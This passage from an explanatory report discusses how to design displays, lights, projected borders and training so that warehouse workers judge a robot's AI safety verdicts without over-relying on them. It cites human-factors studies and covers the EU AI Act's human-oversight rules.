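A display can also make people form their own judgement before it shows the verdict. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. Ventura and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance and can improve how well the person and software perform together, even when explanations are available.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This matters in a warehouse because workers can find ways round a step that annoys them.

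In the aisle, the panel could stay blank until the worker pressed "clear" or "not clear". If this took three seconds and she passed the robot ten times an hour, she would lose half a minute an hour. A reliable look was estimated earlier to save an average of 3.6 seconds of work, so the forced judgement would save barely more time than it took, and it would be a net loss if she began to press "clear" without looking.

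Asking the worker on only one approach in ten would reduce the time taken to three seconds an hour. The engineer could also compare her answers with the recordings to see how well she judges the arm without help, which is otherwise hard to find out, and so how much weight she should give the panel. Not knowing when she will be asked might keep her looking on the other nine approaches, but that would need a separate test.

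### Stated error rates

If workers overestimate a panel of unknown quality, telling them how often it is wrong may help, but the choice of figure matters. In one simulated surveillance task, 60 people tracked a target while an imperfect detector warned them of threats. Those who learned the detector's predictive values or its overall accuracy used it more appropriately than those who learned its hit rate and its rate of correct all-clears. The figure to give workers is therefore the share of the panel's "safe" verdicts that are wrong.

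General warnings about limitations have a smaller effect. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI system's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the result. Before starting, one group learned that small changes to an image's rotation, blur or brightness could change the verdict a great deal. Compared with a group that saw no examples, this warning affected some judgements of individual cases, but not overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Examples of confident and unconfident verdicts made no clear difference.

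The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. It reached this conclusion partly because it measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the system's accuracy on the cases that person saw. The system's accuracy differed between sets of cases, so this distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every verdict at 70%. For trust in individual cases, the sets explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, but only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves. The introductions explained a further 5.4% of the variation in the ratings, so the two influences on the ratings were about equally small.

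Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They had no access to the correct answers, like workers who never find out that a "safe" verdict was wrong. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study made better use of a good aid when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. A supervisor could give workers similar feedback by showing them a few recordings each month in which the panel was wrong, along with a count such as "4 of 916 'safe' verdicts were wrong". This feedback belongs in training, because nobody will read it while walking past the robot.

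### One second to act

A worker who has only a second cannot use most of these features, because she has no time to read a reason, compare a picture with the aisle or enter her own judgement. At the speeds in the warehouse example, she and an approaching robot get 2.6 m closer in that second.

Experiments on graded alarms do not cover a worker who has one second to react. Zirk and colleagues' participants had six seconds per container, Wiczorek and Manzey's had eight, and Zhou's had nine seconds per bag. In one second, the worker probably has time only to decide whether to stop. The robot should therefore slow down by itself when an unexpected "cannot tell" appears, so that she does not have to interpret it.

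A worker notices a sound faster than text because she does not need to be facing the panel. Colcombe found that auditory alerts quickly drew people's attention to the source of the alarm and away from whatever else they were doing. This is a reason to save sound for the few warnings most likely to be right. Even a correct alarm can make a worker stumble if she is carrying a heavy carton.

A display should give a person more time to decide. If it is at the entrance to the aisle, 6 m from a robot that is working in place, a person walking toward the robot sees it three seconds before she comes within 1.2 m of the robot. She can use those seconds to look at the picture and decide whether to enter. Once she is within 1.2 m, the safety function has to protect her.

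### Lights and lines in the workspace

Designers can also put the signal where the hazard is. A light on the robot's arm draws the worker's eyes to what she has to watch. It can show whether the arm is moving, about to move or stopped, and she can check most of this by watching the arm.

Pereira and colleagues warned that a lamp wired directly to their controller's verdict would flicker. The engineer can smooth the signal, but the lamp should still turn red as soon as the verdict is "unsafe" and then stay red until the verdict has been "safe" for, say, a full second. Averaging the last second of verdicts instead would also delay the change to red.

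Augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the real world, can show the border of a safety zone through a headset or a projector. Hietanen, Pieters and colleagues (2020) tested both in *AR-based interaction for human-robot collaborative manufacturing*, in which people and a robot assembled parts of a diesel engine. With the displays, the task took 21 to 24% less time than when people worked separately from the robot, and the robot's idle time fell by 57 to 64%. Users rated the projector more highly than the headset, which the researchers considered not yet suitable for manufacturing.

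In the comparison condition, people and the robot did not share the workspace, so much of the savings may have come from their working at the same time rather than from the border. The savings also don't show whether people would notice a border in the wrong place.

A projected border can look precise and still be dangerously wrong. For the warehouse robot with the fast sensor, the protective separation distance is 1.19 m at full speed and 0.79 m at half speed. If the projector still shows the smaller zone after the robot has sped up, the line is 40 cm too close to the robot. A worker running at 3 m/s needs 1.75 m when the robot is at full speed, so even the correct line for walkers is 56 cm too close. A worker can also stand outside the line and reach across it.

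People may read a line projected on the floor around a robot as a guarantee that everything beyond it is safe. Whether they do is an open question, which a simple experiment could answer by measuring how close people stand to the robot and how often they look at its arm, with and without the line. Until then, it is better to mark the area the arm will sweep, with the words "arm moves here", than to mark a safe area. If the projector fails, the robot should slow down, because people who see no line may assume there is no hazard.

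### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

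The results from Ventura and colleagues give little reason to expect that a warning in the manual about over-reliance on verdicts would change workers' behaviour much. Workers can know about automation bias and still stop looking at the arm after 300 correct verdicts. A test of how often they look and how many false "safe" verdicts they catch would be better evidence of effective oversight than their awareness of the bias.

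Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only robots whose AI is high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the relevant product law requires an independent body to assess that product. A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people. A panel that wrongly shows "safe" could endanger someone, but the Machinery Regulation's assessment rule covers only safety functions, so a purely advisory panel is probably outside Article 14.

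The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which would include robots. During the negotiations, legislators discussed regulating AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead, so a robot maker needs to check in the amended text which law contains its obligations.

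### The panel redesigned

The redesigned system replaces the single panel on the robot's side with a display at the entrance to the aisle and a light on the arm. The display shows a live picture with outlines and one of three messages: "No person detected", "Arm moving: wait" or "Camera blocked: watch the arm". The certified scanner still stops the robot independently of the display and the light.

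| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot slows at a low score, and the worker gets a warning only at a higher one | Zirk and colleagues found fewer misses with a high threshold, but nobody in their study could check the alarm; the division between robot and worker is untested |
| Three messages and no percentage | Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from any format for confidence |
| "No person detected" in place of "safe" | None; the argument is that it exposes missed people |
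| White light in place of green, with a different position for each state | None |
| A separate message when the camera cannot see, or the verdict is old | The error counts in Zhou's settings support it in principle; people did worse with four messages in a very small test |
| Live picture with outlines | Ben Yaakov and colleagues found that merged cues worked best, in a laboratory task |
| The worker judges first on one approach in ten | Experiments support forcing on every decision; occasional forcing is untested |
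| Monthly review of errors | Wiczorek and Meyer found that feedback after each decision helped with a good aid; monthly feedback is untested |
| Light on the arm and a sound for the strongest warnings | Colcombe found that sound draws attention quickly; there is no comparison of positions for the light |

Most of this evidence comes from people at computer screens, who encountered faulty containers or hidden weapons far more often than workers encounter a dangerous swing of the arm. One change could also reduce the benefit of another. After seeing a clear picture at the entrance, a worker might think she has already checked and look at the arm less once she is in the aisle. The engineer should therefore introduce the display on some robots first and compare how often workers look at the arm near those robots with how often they do so near robots that still have the old panel.
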